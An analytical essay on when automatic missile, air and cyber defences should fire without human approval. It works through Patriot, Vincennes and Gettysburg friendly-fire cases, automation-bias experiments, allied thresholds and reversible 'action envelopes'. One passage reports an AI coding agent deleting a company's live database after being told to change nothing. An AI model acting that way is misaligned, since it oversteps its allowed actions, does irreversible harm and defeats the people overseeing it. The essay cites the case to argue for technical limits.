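
Gopalaswamy and Dant complain that Guetlein has described a slider "without deciding who moves it". They ask who declares that the threat has accelerated, which engagements the system would take on by itself and which it would refuse, and what it would do with a track that looks like both a launch and a cloud of debris. They point out that governments settled similar questions about nuclear weapons through doctrine and law, not software. They searched the programme's contract awards and found interceptors, spacecraft and launches, but no rule connecting a sensor to a weapon and no test of such a rule.

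The last point needs some qualification, because the programme has tested its command system twice, in December 2025 and the following summer, according to MeriTalk's *First Golden Dome Site Is Operational*. The summer tests covered software and the links from sensors to weapons (DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026)). But a working link does not show that anyone has decided who may use it. Gopalaswamy and Dant's question is a good one, even though they write from inside the industry and their remedy would create work there. They want the government to require a separate decision layer, with a neutral contractor to integrate it.

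Officials may have decided who switches the defence to automatic without making it public. Guetlein says he deliberately keeps the architecture from the public and shares it with those who need it. But officers were still settling fairly basic matters in October 2026. Rafferty's task force of about 100 people had produced a concept of operations in February. It planned to meet again in late October to sort out the roles of the three main operations centres, two in Colorado and one in Florida, according to Executive Gov's *JTF-Gold Adds Cyber Defense Mission for Golden Dome*.

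How those centres share authority would matter a lot. Suppose, for illustration, that each can vote to switch the defence to automatic. Each has a 1% chance of voting to switch when there is no attack and a 10% chance of failing to when there is one.

| Rule for switching | Switches with no attack | Fails to switch in an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Any one centre may switch | 3% | 0.1% |
| Two must agree | 0.03% | 2.8% |
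| All three must agree | 0.0001% | 27% |

The most nervous officer on duty effectively decides if any one of the three centres can switch the defence to automatic, and the most hesitant decides if all three must agree. Requiring two of the three to agree seems a sensible compromise, provided that the centres make their mistakes independently. If all three see the same false track, they will probably make the same mistake, and the voting rule will hardly matter.

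An opponent who learns what triggers the switch to automatic mode can exploit it. An attacker can stay just below the trigger so that American operators keep approving shots one at a time until it is too late. It can also cross the trigger on purpose, perhaps with a few cheap missiles, and then send decoys to use up the automatic defence's interceptors or wait for it to shoot down something harmless. A speaker in CSIS's *Golden Dome One Year In*, a think-tank discussion, worried that China might fire a single missile at the United States to test its resolve before invading Taiwan. If the United States switched modes in response, China might also learn where the trigger lies.

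Keeping the trigger secret helps only until someone sets it off. A trigger that depends partly on a person's judgement is harder to predict, but it is slower and may be too slow against the fastest missiles.

### How a switch goes wrong

If the same sensors prompt officers to switch a defence to automatic and then trigger its shot, the officers' decision is no longer a check on the shot. Suppose that in any year there is a 1% chance that officers wrongly switch to automatic, and a 1% chance that a false track meets the firing rules. The chance of both is 1 in 10,000 if the errors are unrelated, but 1 in 100 if one false track causes both.

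In 2003, after a Patriot unit mistakenly engaged an aircraft, commanders left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, apparently because they wanted a second look before any shot. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. In response, the officer directing the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. Because a battery was on automatic, the first available launcher fired at the false track. Hawley calls the instruction "tantamount to an order to engage".

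The obvious precaution is to base the switch to automatic on something other than the radar picture, such as intelligence about an attack being prepared. Japan's defence minister did this in 2023, when he issued a destruction order because North Korea had announced a launch. Golden Dome's design may make this harder, because Guetlein wants to combine military, commercial and some allied sensors in one system. That should produce a better picture but leave fewer outside sources to check it against.

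Another danger is that nobody switches back. Let a be the chance of an attack on a given day, f the chance that automatic mode fires at something harmless that day, G the loss that automatic mode prevents if an attack comes, and L the loss from a mistaken shot. Staying in automatic mode is worthwhile when

a × G > f × L.

If G and L are equal and f is 1 in 10,000, automatic mode makes sense while the daily chance of attack, a, is above 1 in 10,000. A ceasefire can reduce a to far below that overnight, while f stays the same or rises as airliners return. Commanders are more likely to be late switching automatic mode off than late switching it on, because the first missile makes it clear that the danger has begun, but radar can't show when it has ended.

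A timer would help by returning the system to "approval required" after, say, twelve hours unless an officer renewed the order and gave a reason. It might run out during an attack, so it should warn the crew well beforehand. The timer would do less about the longer drift that Hawley describes, in which an emergency setting became normal over a decade, because officers could renew the order every twelve hours out of habit.

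Officers also have reasons to switch early. The crew of the Stark was still making the change when the missiles arrived, and a boost-phase defence has to be on automatic before the enemy fires. An officer who switches early and sees no attack will usually not be questioned about it, while one who switches late may lose a ship or a city. Switching early slightly raises the risk of a mistaken shot, but on most days nobody notices that risk, and it falls largely on people outside the command centre.

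### Allies with different thresholds

Allies can share a defence and disagree about whether to set it to automatic. In *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question*, Oktenli (2026) imagines a network on which one ally requires a person to authorise each engagement, a second permits automatic engagement within a pre-approved area, and a third treats the same shot as routine self-defence. In practice, allies' policies do differ. Germany's 2021 coalition agreement rejected lethal autonomous weapons that are entirely outside human control. US policy permits lethal autonomous weapons subject to "appropriate levels of human judgment", a standard that American officials describe as deliberately flexible.

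Oktenli notes that NATO's principles for the responsible use of AI do not settle which ally's threshold applies when two systems act together in the same second. He says responsibility could fall on the state whose weapon fired, the state whose sensors supplied the track, or the commander whose network settings fixed the threshold. Nobody has chosen between them in advance, so a cautious government could find out afterwards that it had taken part in a strike that its own rules forbade.

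He proposes that each state declare its threshold in machine-readable form before the allies field a shared system. A declaration might state, for example, which kinds of target a system may engage, in what area, and whether a person must approve. The system would apply the most restrictive declaration by default and record which threshold it used. Allies would also practise handling disagreements by including conflicting thresholds in their exercises.

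Recording the threshold and rehearsing disagreements seem worth doing whatever else allies decide. The restrictive default is more doubtful for defence. Oktenli's main example is a chain of attack drones, where holding fire usually means losing a target, but holding fire in missile defence can mean losing a city. Suppose a missile is heading for country B, which permits automatic fire, and country A, which shares the system, requires approval of every shot. If operators have 12 seconds for eight missiles, A's rule may stop B from defending itself with its own interceptors. B would have good reason to leave the system or to press A to loosen its declaration.

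The allies might do better to apply each country's rule to what that country contributes. A's rule could govern A's launchers and any shot likely to drop debris on A, while B's rule could govern B's launchers when they defend B. The case is harder when A's radar supplies the track for B's shot. A could refuse to pass tracks to a system in automatic mode, but B would need to know this before an attack.

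NATO has already agreed common rules for ballistic missile defence, though they are secret, so the gap Oktenli describes is probably wider for drones and newer autonomous systems. It may also apply to Golden Dome. Guetlein told the Senate that his office would "eventually" integrate allied capabilities, and an ally whose radar supplies data to the system will want to know what setting the Americans have chosen.

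### Whether switching is a political decision

Changing a system's mode amounts to a decision to release force if the system will then fire unless someone stops it. A supervisor who can still stop the shot shares in that decision only if they have enough time to do so. Whether the decision is also political depends on who ordered the change and what they knew.

A captain who puts a gun on automatic in a war zone is making a military decision under a permission that political leaders gave to every unit, so asking a minister to approve it would be odd. Golden Dome is different, because a mistaken shot over another nuclear power might look like the start of a war. An officer who moves the scale because they think the threat has accelerated releases force without a political decision.

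The decision to switch could become political in two ways. A president or defence secretary could order the change in person, for a named threat and a fixed period, much as Japan's minister does with a destruction order. Or political leaders could write the trigger beforehand in terms an officer can check, such as two different kinds of sensor confirming a launch from a particular country. "The threat accelerates" does not meet that standard, because two careful officers could disagree about whether it had happened. Guetlein may have given the president something more precise in private. Congress's budget analysts could not say, because the Pentagon has refused their requests for briefings, according to the Arms Control Association.

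A single scale "from none to fully automated" may also be the wrong control, because it combines the political judgement that a raid is an attack with the calculation of which interceptor to fire at which missile. With separate switches, a president or a named deputy could decide once that the whole raid was an attack and leave the calculation to computers. This might work against warheads coasting through space, if communications hold, but not in the boost phase, where the president would have to judge an attack before it happened.

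## Supervision during the engagement, and what past errors show

When a defensive system is in automatic mode, the supervisor at the screen is the last person who can prevent a mistaken shot. Most systems have an override, but the supervisor has to complete five steps before it is too late to use it.

### A veto in five steps

| Step | What has to happen | Why it may not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The supervisor sees that the system is about to fire | Too many tracks, other duties, or a long quiet watch |
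| Understand | The supervisor works out which object the system has chosen, and why | The screen shows a symbol and a label but no reasons |
| Doubt | The supervisor finds grounds to think the label is wrong | All the supervisor's information comes from the same sensors |
| Act | The supervisor presses the override or gives the order | Fear of letting a real missile through |
| Stop | The system halts, or the interceptor destroys itself | The order arrives too late, or nobody hears it |

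The veto works only if the times for all five steps add up to less than the veto window.

That window is often shorter than the time budget suggests. In the earlier example of a ship facing a fast missile, a crew that held fire had about 12 seconds to decide. A ship on automatic launches as soon as tracking ends, and its interceptor meets the missile about 11 seconds later. If the crew can abort an interceptor in flight, it has those 11 seconds to veto the launch. If it cannot, it has almost no time. In the driving studies that Viteznik cites, drivers took about seven seconds to gain useful awareness, which would leave the crew four seconds to doubt the launch, act and stop the interceptor.

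A veto can also fail when there is plenty of time. If it takes five steps and each independently succeeds nine times in ten, the whole sequence succeeds only 59% of the time.

Doubt is probably the hardest step, because it requires information the system has not already used. Admiral Woodward could hold fire in 1982 because he was not committed to the description, even though the aircraft fitted it. A supervisor who sees only a symbol marked "missile" has little basis for doubting that label.

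Supervisors can also err by doubting the system too readily and stopping correct shots. Suppose a supervisor watching the classifier from the earlier section on firing rules vetoes half of all mistaken shots and 5% of correct ones. Where half the tracks are hostile, about 10 of every 1,000 flags are wrong, so the supervisor prevents 5 mistaken shots and blocks about 50 correct ones. Where only one track in a hundred is hostile, about 510 of every 1,000 flags are wrong, so the same supervisor prevents 255 mistaken shots and blocks about 25 correct ones. Supervision therefore helps most where attacks are rare, but supervisors there get the least practice and have the most reason to stop paying attention.

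### From control to supervision

Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, argue that air-defence operators have moved from active control to passive supervision. They draw on the catalogue of twenty-eight systems described earlier and a closer study of four that shot down civilian or friendly aircraft. As armed forces gave machines more tasks, operators were left with what Bode and Watts call "minimal but impossibly complex roles". An operator has little to do for most of a watch and must then judge, within seconds, a process that the machine has nearly finished.

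Bode and Watts call this control meaningless in two senses. Operators cannot deliberate, because the systems are too fast and the tasks too complex. People have also come to expect less of human control over the decades, as each new transfer of work to the machine made a smaller human role seem normal. No government announced this change as a policy. Bode and Watts think it came about through practice, and they worry that this smaller role will become the standard for newer weapons.

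They name three conditions for meaningful control: the operator must understand how the system chooses targets and where it is weak, understand the situation, and be able to scrutinise the machine's choice instead of trusting it too much. The operator must also be able to abort. These conditions correspond closely to the steps of a veto, and the first and third make doubt possible. They think training helps but cannot solve the problem by itself.

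Their argument about the operator's role is persuasive. But they selected the four systems for having failed, so it is harder to say how often the problem leads to a wrong shot. They also treat control at the moment of use as decisive and give less weight to control during development. Anyone who defends pre-authorised responses has to reject that ranking, at least for the fastest threats, and argue that people can exercise enough control beforehand.

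Oktenli goes further in an article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Army's academy at West Point. The views are his own. He argues that if a system acts by default and finishes before a person can intervene, it has in practice acted without authority. The commander then has to answer for the result of a decision they did not make. He adds that checking each action separately may not help, because a series of harmless-looking steps can add up to serious harm.

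Oktenli's argument goes too far for the defences discussed here. A captain who sets a gun to automatic has authorised it to fire at whatever meets the rules, and that authority still holds when the gun fires too quickly for anyone to review the shot. But the captain gave it with certain targets in mind. When Jarrett's gun fired on chaff, its firing rules allowed the shot, but nobody had meant to authorise it. A narrower version of the argument seems right: if nobody can review a shot in time, its authority can come only from the earlier permission, and depends on how well that permission describes the target.

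His remedy is to make a system pause before a high-stakes action and abort if authorisation does not arrive. He has in mind cases such as an attack drone near protected civilian buildings, where waiting does little harm. But a ship that aborts its defence because nobody answered in 11 seconds may be hit. He also proposes putting the check on authority outside the AI system, so that an enemy who deceives the system does not also deceive the check. This fits defence better, and in air defence it would mean giving the supervisor a source of information that the classifier does not use.

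### Experiments on automation bias

Supervisors may also trust the machine too much. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) define automation bias as over-reliance on an automated system, which can persist even when other information contradicts the system. The opposite is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a system's advice despite good reason to follow it.

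Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested both on a task that resembles air defence. They surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by their features and practised on five, with feedback. They then judged ten more, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and parts of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds, after the participant answered, a teammate offered an identification, and the participant could keep or change the first answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the teammate was an algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had finished its testing and training, and whether its identification was right.

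Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. The estimated chance that they changed an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI produces overconfidence in it, and that more knowledge corrects this. People who got every practice aircraft wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got them all right.

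Switching is an imperfect measure of bias, because half the advice was correct. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, when guessing would have produced 2.5, so it was quite sensible for them to take advice.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the test on future officers, comparing 236 West Point cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. The main comparison covers the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against what they saw. Of all these rounds, including those in which the AI was right, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% and the civilians in 9.0%. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and opinions of AI.

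Cadets also paid more attention than the civilians to how well tested the adviser was. They switched in 8.5% of cases when it had finished testing and 4.6% when it had not, while the civilians' rate hardly differed.

Both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, which Kahn and colleagues interpret as algorithm aversion. This figure is probably too high. They say they counted only rounds in which the advice contradicted a participant's first answer, but the cadets' total of 516 rounds is close to the roughly 524 easier rounds in which the design would have given them any AI advice. The total therefore seems to include rounds in which cadets already agreed with the AI's correct advice and had nothing to change.

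The study's results for cadets are encouraging, but they do not establish that training caused the difference between cadets and civilians. The cadets were volunteers from one academy, answered three years after the civilians, and were better at the task, with 77% correct in practice against the civilians' 52%.

Both experiments also differ from supervising an automatic weapon because participants formed their own opinion before they saw the machine's, and their own answer stood if they did nothing. A supervisor of a gun in automatic mode sees the machine's label first, and the gun fires if the supervisor does nothing. These differences ought to make deference more common among such supervisors, though neither experiment can show by how much. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the system did not prompt them.

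### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

Patriot batteries were involved in three friendly-fire incidents during the invasion of Iraq. The first killed the two-man crew of a British Tornado returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait at 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*.

The error began in planning, with the criteria that Patriot's software used to recognise anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal and so would threaten the battery itself. The criteria were based on missiles available anywhere in the world, rather than those Iraq was likely to have, and were so broad that a jet descending towards its base could meet them. The RAF's board of inquiry said that they should have been much tighter.

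The crew launched the missile, so the shot had human approval. They had about a minute to decide, and they saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile heading towards them. The system queried the aircraft's friend-or-foe equipment, which had failed and did not answer. The crew had trained to react quickly and trust the system. The battery was also working alone, without the communications equipment that would have given it a wider picture of the air traffic. The board thought this picture would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. It also thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the aircraft changed course.

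The board identified causes but did not blame individuals. Caplin (2004), then a junior British defence minister, told Parliament that the battery had misidentified the Tornado while following its self-defence rules of engagement, and that the incident had no single cause. If the battery followed the rules, much of the fault lies in the threat criteria in the rules and the software. Tighter criteria would have depended on correct intelligence about Iraq's weapons, and might have let through a missile that nobody knew Iraq had.

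Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that, in the second incident, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked an American fighter and the pilot bombed a radar in response. Although the battery had not fired, the pilot treated the tracking as an attack and acted in self-defence, much as the Patriot crew had done against the Tornado.

The third incident was the accidental launch described in the previous section, when a battery in automatic mode fired after an order to bring launchers "to ready". The Register (2004) reported that on 2 April two Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

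Officials had known for some time that Patriot had trouble identifying friendly aircraft. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) describes an Army briefing which said that exercises in the region had already shown too few positive identifications. The briefing recommended manual operation and urged the Army to avoid "autonomous fire units", the Patriot term for batteries cut off from their headquarters, like the one that shot down the Tornado. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, reviewed all three incidents. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, the board called the underlying problem "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

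### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on its way from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board. The captain, Will Rogers, approved the shot himself.

His crew expected an attack. Intelligence reports had warned that Iran had moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas airport, which military and civilian aircraft shared. The Stark had lost 37 sailors in the same waters fourteen months earlier, and the Navy had since stressed that captains did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. The Vincennes was also fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off.

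The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Rogers had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of the aircraft as a possible threat and deciding to fire. That is more than three times as long as the crew in the earlier example had against a slow missile. Rogers's crew used some of that time to send radio warnings, which the airliner did not answer. Rogers acted on what his crew told him. One operator had linked the aircraft to a military identification signal, which probably came from another aircraft at the airport. Others reported that it was descending towards the ship, although the ship's own data showed it climbing.

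Fogarty's inquiry found that Aegis had worked as designed and that the crew, under stress, had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack it expected. The inquiry considered Rogers' decision reasonable given what he had heard, and held Iran partly responsible for letting an airliner fly near a battle. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci rejected a proposed letter of censure for the officer who coordinated the ship's air defence, so nobody on board faced discipline.

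Kahn and colleagues treat the case as algorithm aversion, and write that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner but the crew rejected its output. This slightly overstates what Aegis did. It had the correct altitude and signal, but someone still had to conclude from them that the aircraft was an airliner, so the crew's error was as much a misunderstanding as a lack of trust. The case is still a serious problem for the view that putting a person in the loop is enough. The Vincennes crew had correct data and read an attack into it, whereas the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado believed a wrong label.

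### USS Gettysburg, 2024

Just before midnight GMT on 21 December 2024, the American cruiser Gettysburg fired two missiles at two US Navy F/A-18s that were returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One missile hit a jet after both of its crew members had ejected. The other missed the second jet by one or two aircraft lengths.

The crew in Gettysburg's command centre believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed, so they had labelled the two jets "unknown" instead of "friendly", as Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports from the Navy's investigation. They also assumed that two systems for recognising friendly aircraft were working: the friend-or-foe system and Link 16, a data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions. Both had been failing for weeks, and Link 16 had gone down for about three hours that evening. According to The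 War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the sailors on watch did not know that the friend-or-foe system was not working.

Other sources of information were also weaker than usual. The ship had reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and the early-warning aircraft overhead had radar problems. The Houthis had answered American strikes sooner than expected, with drones and anti-ship missiles, so the crew had good reason to expect an attack.

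The captain decided to fire, and the ship launched both missiles within about a minute. On the carrier, the strike group's legal officer noticed friendly aircraft where the display had shown an enemy missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." Yet the battle watch captain, the duty officer, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. The War Zone reports that people on Gettysburg ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

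Somebody had therefore noticed, understood and doubted, but the veto failed at the last two steps. Both missiles had reached or missed their targets well before five minutes had passed. The crew had also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire at it.

The investigators mainly blamed the captain. They found that his decision was wrong given all the information available to him, and that he had poor awareness of the situation, which his team could not help him regain. They also criticised people throughout the chain of command for relying too heavily on the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps*. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's own summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), cites too little training together and "forceful backup" on the cruiser, and poor cohesion across the group.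 Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group.

The Navy relieved the captain, Justin Hodges, in January 2025. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess the risk that had built up in the group. The Navy later found that the friend-or-foe problem affected ships across the fleet, and spent more than $55 million fixing faults in Aegis. It blacked out names and punishments in the published report, which makes it hard to judge how far up the chain of command the consequences went.

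A captain who fires because the equipment shows no friendly aircraft has made a human decision, but a fault in the equipment may have largely determined it. An automatic system with the same inputs might well have fired too. If the captain had known about the fault, he would have had a reason to wait that was missing from the software's inputs.

### Failures to fire

Holding fire can also kill people. A drone killed three soldiers and injured dozens of other people at Tower 22 on 28 January 2024, and Gopalaswamy and Dant blame the failure to fire on confusion with a friendly drone. On most days, it was reasonable to assume that an approaching drone was probably friendly. If this account is right, the crew needed approval to fire, and the kind of doubt that in other cases keeps crews from shooting down airliners kept this one from shooting down the attacking drone.

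Officials also gave reporters another explanation, that the drone flew too low for anyone to detect, in which case automatic mode would have made no difference. If the crew instead saw it and hesitated, a system set to fire on unidentified drones might have saved the three soldiers, though it might also have shot down American drones on earlier days.

The Stark's error was also a failure to fire. The Navy relieved its captain of command and reprimanded him, whereas the captain of Vincennes, who killed 290 people by firing, kept his command. Kahn and colleagues note that psychologists have found people usually blame harmful inaction less than harmful action. The Navy did the opposite in these two cases, and a captain who compared them might have concluded that it was safer to fire. The dismissal of Gettysburg's captain suggests the opposite. Such precedents may well influence a supervisor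 who has a few seconds to decide on a veto, regardless of the firing rules.

### What the cases can and cannot show

In most of these cases, part of the error was in place before the target appeared. Engineers had written the Patriot criteria years earlier, and Gettysburg's equipment had been faulty for weeks. Some of this pattern arises because investigators looking back from an accident nearly always find an earlier fault. The same faults were present on many days when nobody fired on friendly forces. But where a fault affects every ship or battery, as the friend-or-foe problem did, fixing it beforehand is more promising than relying on a supervisor to catch each mistake.

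The cases are a poor basis for estimating error rates. In 2003, Patriot batteries shot down the two friendly aircraft and appear to have shot down nine Iraqi missiles, so friendly aircraft made up about 18% of the objects they shot down. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same campaign, so the risk to a friendly aircraft on a typical flight was about 0.005%. Neither figure is the chance that a battery will make a mistake next time, with different software and different traffic. Even if the campaign were a fair sample, two accidents are too few for a precise estimate, because they would be consistent with an underlying average of anywhere from about 0.2 to 7 accidents per campaign.

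The public record is also not a fair sample. Inquiries follow when a navy shoots down an airliner or one of its own jets, but an automatic gun that fires at a flock of birds and hits nothing may leave only a log entry. Successful vetoes are even harder to find, because a supervisor who stops a mistaken shot prevents the accident that would have led to an inquiry. The record therefore consists mostly of failed supervision, and it would look much the same whether supervisors caught one mistake in ten or nine in ten.

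For the same reason, the death tolls cannot show whether people or machines make better decisions. Captain Rogers' decision killed far more people than Patriot's automatic mode did in 2003, but mainly because his target was an airliner.

Armed forces could get better figures by running a defence in automatic mode in real traffic, with its launchers disconnected, and recording every object it would have fired at. If supervisors worked at the screens as usual, the records would also show how many mistaken shots they would have stopped in time and how many correct ones they would have blocked. The test's main weakness is that the supervisors would know no missile was coming.

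## Automatic responses in cyberspace and orbit

A Phalanx gun can stop a missile heading for its ship without anyone knowing who launched it. Shooting the missile down harms nobody else as long as the gun has picked the right target and the debris falls into the sea. Other automatic responses target the source of an attack. They might shut down a server abroad, disable a satellite or fire on a launcher, and the server, satellite or launcher may turn out to belong to someone other than the attacker.

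Counterattacking an attacker's systems requires attribution, which means working out who is responsible. Suppose that software estimates a 95% chance that some traffic is an attack, an 80% chance that it has identified the state behind it, and a 70% chance that the server sending it does nothing else of importance. Blocking the traffic requires only the first judgement to be right, but a counterattack requires all three, and the chance of that is only about 53% if the judgements are independent.

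Attackers often disguise the origin of their attacks by routing them through other people's computers, as Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, explains in *Will Cyber Autonomy Undercut Democratic Accountability?* (2020). A counterattack can therefore hit a bystander's computers, and the bystander's government may retaliate. Even if the counterattack hits the attacker's own computers, the government of the country where they are located may see it as a foreign attack rather than as defence.

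Speed is also a weaker reason for automating a counterattack than for automating a response that only stops the incoming attack. An interceptor has to launch within seconds because the missile is about to arrive. Destroying the launcher does not stop that missile, but it may prevent the next one. The time available for that is often minutes, depending on how soon the launcher can fire again or drive away. In cyberspace, blocking hostile traffic usually protects a network as quickly as disabling the sender would. The main exception is a flood of traffic too large to block.

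US weapons policy makes a similar distinction. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It exempts supervised systems that defend crewed bases, ships and vehicles by intercepting attacks that leave little time to respond or come in large numbers. An automatic strike on a launcher would be hard to fit into that exemption.

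### From one's own machine to a server abroad

The table orders cyber responses by how far they reach. The last column describes common practice, which varies between countries.

| Response | Whose systems it touches | Risk if it is a mistake | Who normally authorises it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate one of one's own machines | The defender's | Losing a service | Network operators, under standing orders |
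| Block or slow incoming traffic | The defender's | Cutting off legitimate users | Network operators, under standing orders |
| Ask a provider abroad to shut down a server | The provider's, with its consent | Delay or embarrassment | Police, diplomats or security officials |
| Secretly enter a server abroad to gather information | Someone else's | Discovery, which may look like preparation for an attack | Political leaders, or people to whom they have delegated authority |
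| Disrupt a server abroad | Someone else's | Harm to bystanders, retaliation | Political leaders, or people to whom they have delegated authority |
| Cause physical damage or death abroad | Someone else's | War | The most senior political leaders |

Defenders normally need political authority to enter a system without its owner's consent. Deeks draws a similar line. She argues that fending off an attack inside one's own network falls under the power to repel attacks that many constitutions give to governments, but that a response outside the network raises the chance of error and escalation and so also concerns legislatures.

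The case for automation is strongest in the first two rows. Deeks cites Tutelage, a Pentagon tool that inspects three million packets of data per second on an unclassified network. At one second per packet, a person would need about 35 days to check one second of traffic.

Software can also repair its own side's systems. According to Ghanem's *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), automatic systems found 54 of the 63 flaws that organisers had planted for the final of a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. They produced accepted patches for 68% of the flaws they found, or about 37. The systems did not need to access an attacker's computer to do this.

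Some governments have also looked into automating the responses in the later rows. Deeks writes that the US National Security Agency reportedly developed, or tried to develop, software that would automatically detect an attack, stop it and launch a counterattack. Robert Work, the former US deputy defence secretary, accepted that the United States might need automatic counterattacks, but warned that one might inadvertently crash an aircraft.

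### Delegated authority in the United States

Under Barack Obama, several American agencies reviewed cyber operations together, and these reviews could take a long time. Before a planned operation to sabotage computer services used by Islamic State, the agencies argued for weeks about whether to tell the countries that hosted the services. Officials would have to settle that question before an automatic counterattack began.

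In 2018 Donald Trump replaced the process with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13). It delegates authority for timely cyber operations to the Secretary of Defense and was still classified in June 2025, according to DefenseScoop (2025). MeriTalk quotes the Pentagon's general counsel as saying that it allows the president to delegate "well-defined authorities" for time-sensitive operations. PubKGroup's *Biden Administration Reconsidering “Unprecedented” Authorities for Military Cyber Operations* reported that the military could then start some operations without first asking the White House.

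Under section 1642 of the 2019 defence authorisation act, the president and the Secretary of Defense may determine that Russia, China, North Korea or Iran is conducting an "active, systematic, and ongoing campaign of attacks" against the United States in cyberspace. They may then authorise the secretary, acting through Cyber Command, to take "appropriate and proportional action in foreign cyberspace" to disrupt, defeat and deter the attacks. The secretary must report to the defence committees of Congress within 48 hours of an operation.

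Section 1642 might support an automatic counterattack, because it requires the leaders to make a determination about a campaign rather than about each attack. But Deeks points out that the software would have to respond only to attacks that bore the signature of one of the four countries. A fifth country could imitate North Korean methods to provoke an American response against North Korea.

Both arrangements appear to be still in force. The Biden administration reviewed NSPM-13, and in a statement published by WisPolitics, Representative Mike Gallagher urged the president to leave it alone for the sake of speed. Outsiders cannot tell exactly what the review changed. In August 2026, *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled Crime*, by the law firm Wiley, still compared a new programme with NSPM-13.

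In the White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), Trump set up a programme that lets vetted American companies spy on foreign criminal groups and disrupt their computers on the government's behalf. Two directors, from the Departments of Justice and Homeland Security, must review each operation and approve it in writing before the company acts. They may not approve an operation likely to kill or seriously injure anyone, or to amount to a use of force under international law. A company that finds it has exceeded its limits, for instance by hitting a computer in the United States, must stop and report it at once.

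These rules still require a person to authorise every operation. They simplify attribution by requiring officials to assume that a foreign group is neither part of a government nor wholly under its direction, unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. If the assumption is wrong, an operation approved against criminals is actually an operation against a state. The assumption therefore has political consequences, but in this case a president has signed it.

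Under the publicly available arrangements, people authorise operations abroad either one at a time or against a named opponent. The classified text of NSPM-13 may allow broader authorisation.

### Action envelopes and reversibility

Mohamed Chahine Ghanem, a computer scientist at Keele University, proposes a way to pre-authorise fast responses in civilian software. An accountable person defines an "action envelope", which lists the actions the system may take by itself and the limits on them. Each action must be reversible "on a timescale the organisation can tolerate". The system carries out these actions at once, a supervisor can stop it, and people audit a sample afterwards. Any other action needs approval first, and if there is no time to get approval, the system may not take it.

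For example, the system may block a suspicious source if the block expires automatically. It may isolate a working machine without a person's approval only if staff have tested a way to restore it. Only people may change the envelope. Besides reversibility, Ghanem considers how much harm a mistake would do, how urgent the action is, whether it can be checked independently, and whether an attacker could manipulate the information behind it.

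Technical limits on what a system can do matter more than the instructions it receives. In 2025 an AI coding agent deleted a company's live database even though people had told it not to change anything, and the company recovered the data only because a backup existed. The vendor responded by separating test data from live data and making changes easier to undo.

One can write the reversibility test as an inequality. An action passes if

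time to notice the mistake + time to undo it < time until lasting harm.

Suppose a system wrongly blocks a supplier, and staff take 20 minutes to notice and another five to restore access. The 25-minute outage would hardly affect an office that orders paper through that supplier, but it could be too long for a hospital that receives test results over the connection.

Automatic defence of a military network can fail the test even when it affects only its own side's machines. The cruiser Gettysburg shot down an American jet on an evening when the ship's data network had failed. If a cyber defence isolates the machine running such a network, technicians can reconnect it later, but nobody can reverse what the crew does in the meantime. The envelope for a warship therefore has to depend on what the ship is doing.

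Automatic responses usually fail the test abroad. The defender has backups of its own network and knows what the software changed there, but on a foreign server someone else has the backups and that knowledge. The defender can stop attacking the server, but the other government will still know that someone attacked it. Margulies (2020), in *Autonomous Weapons in the Cyber Domain*, proposes that a state using autonomous cyber responses should help repair the networks it damages in third countries. That would limit the harm to bystanders, though the offer may come well after their government has decided how to respond.

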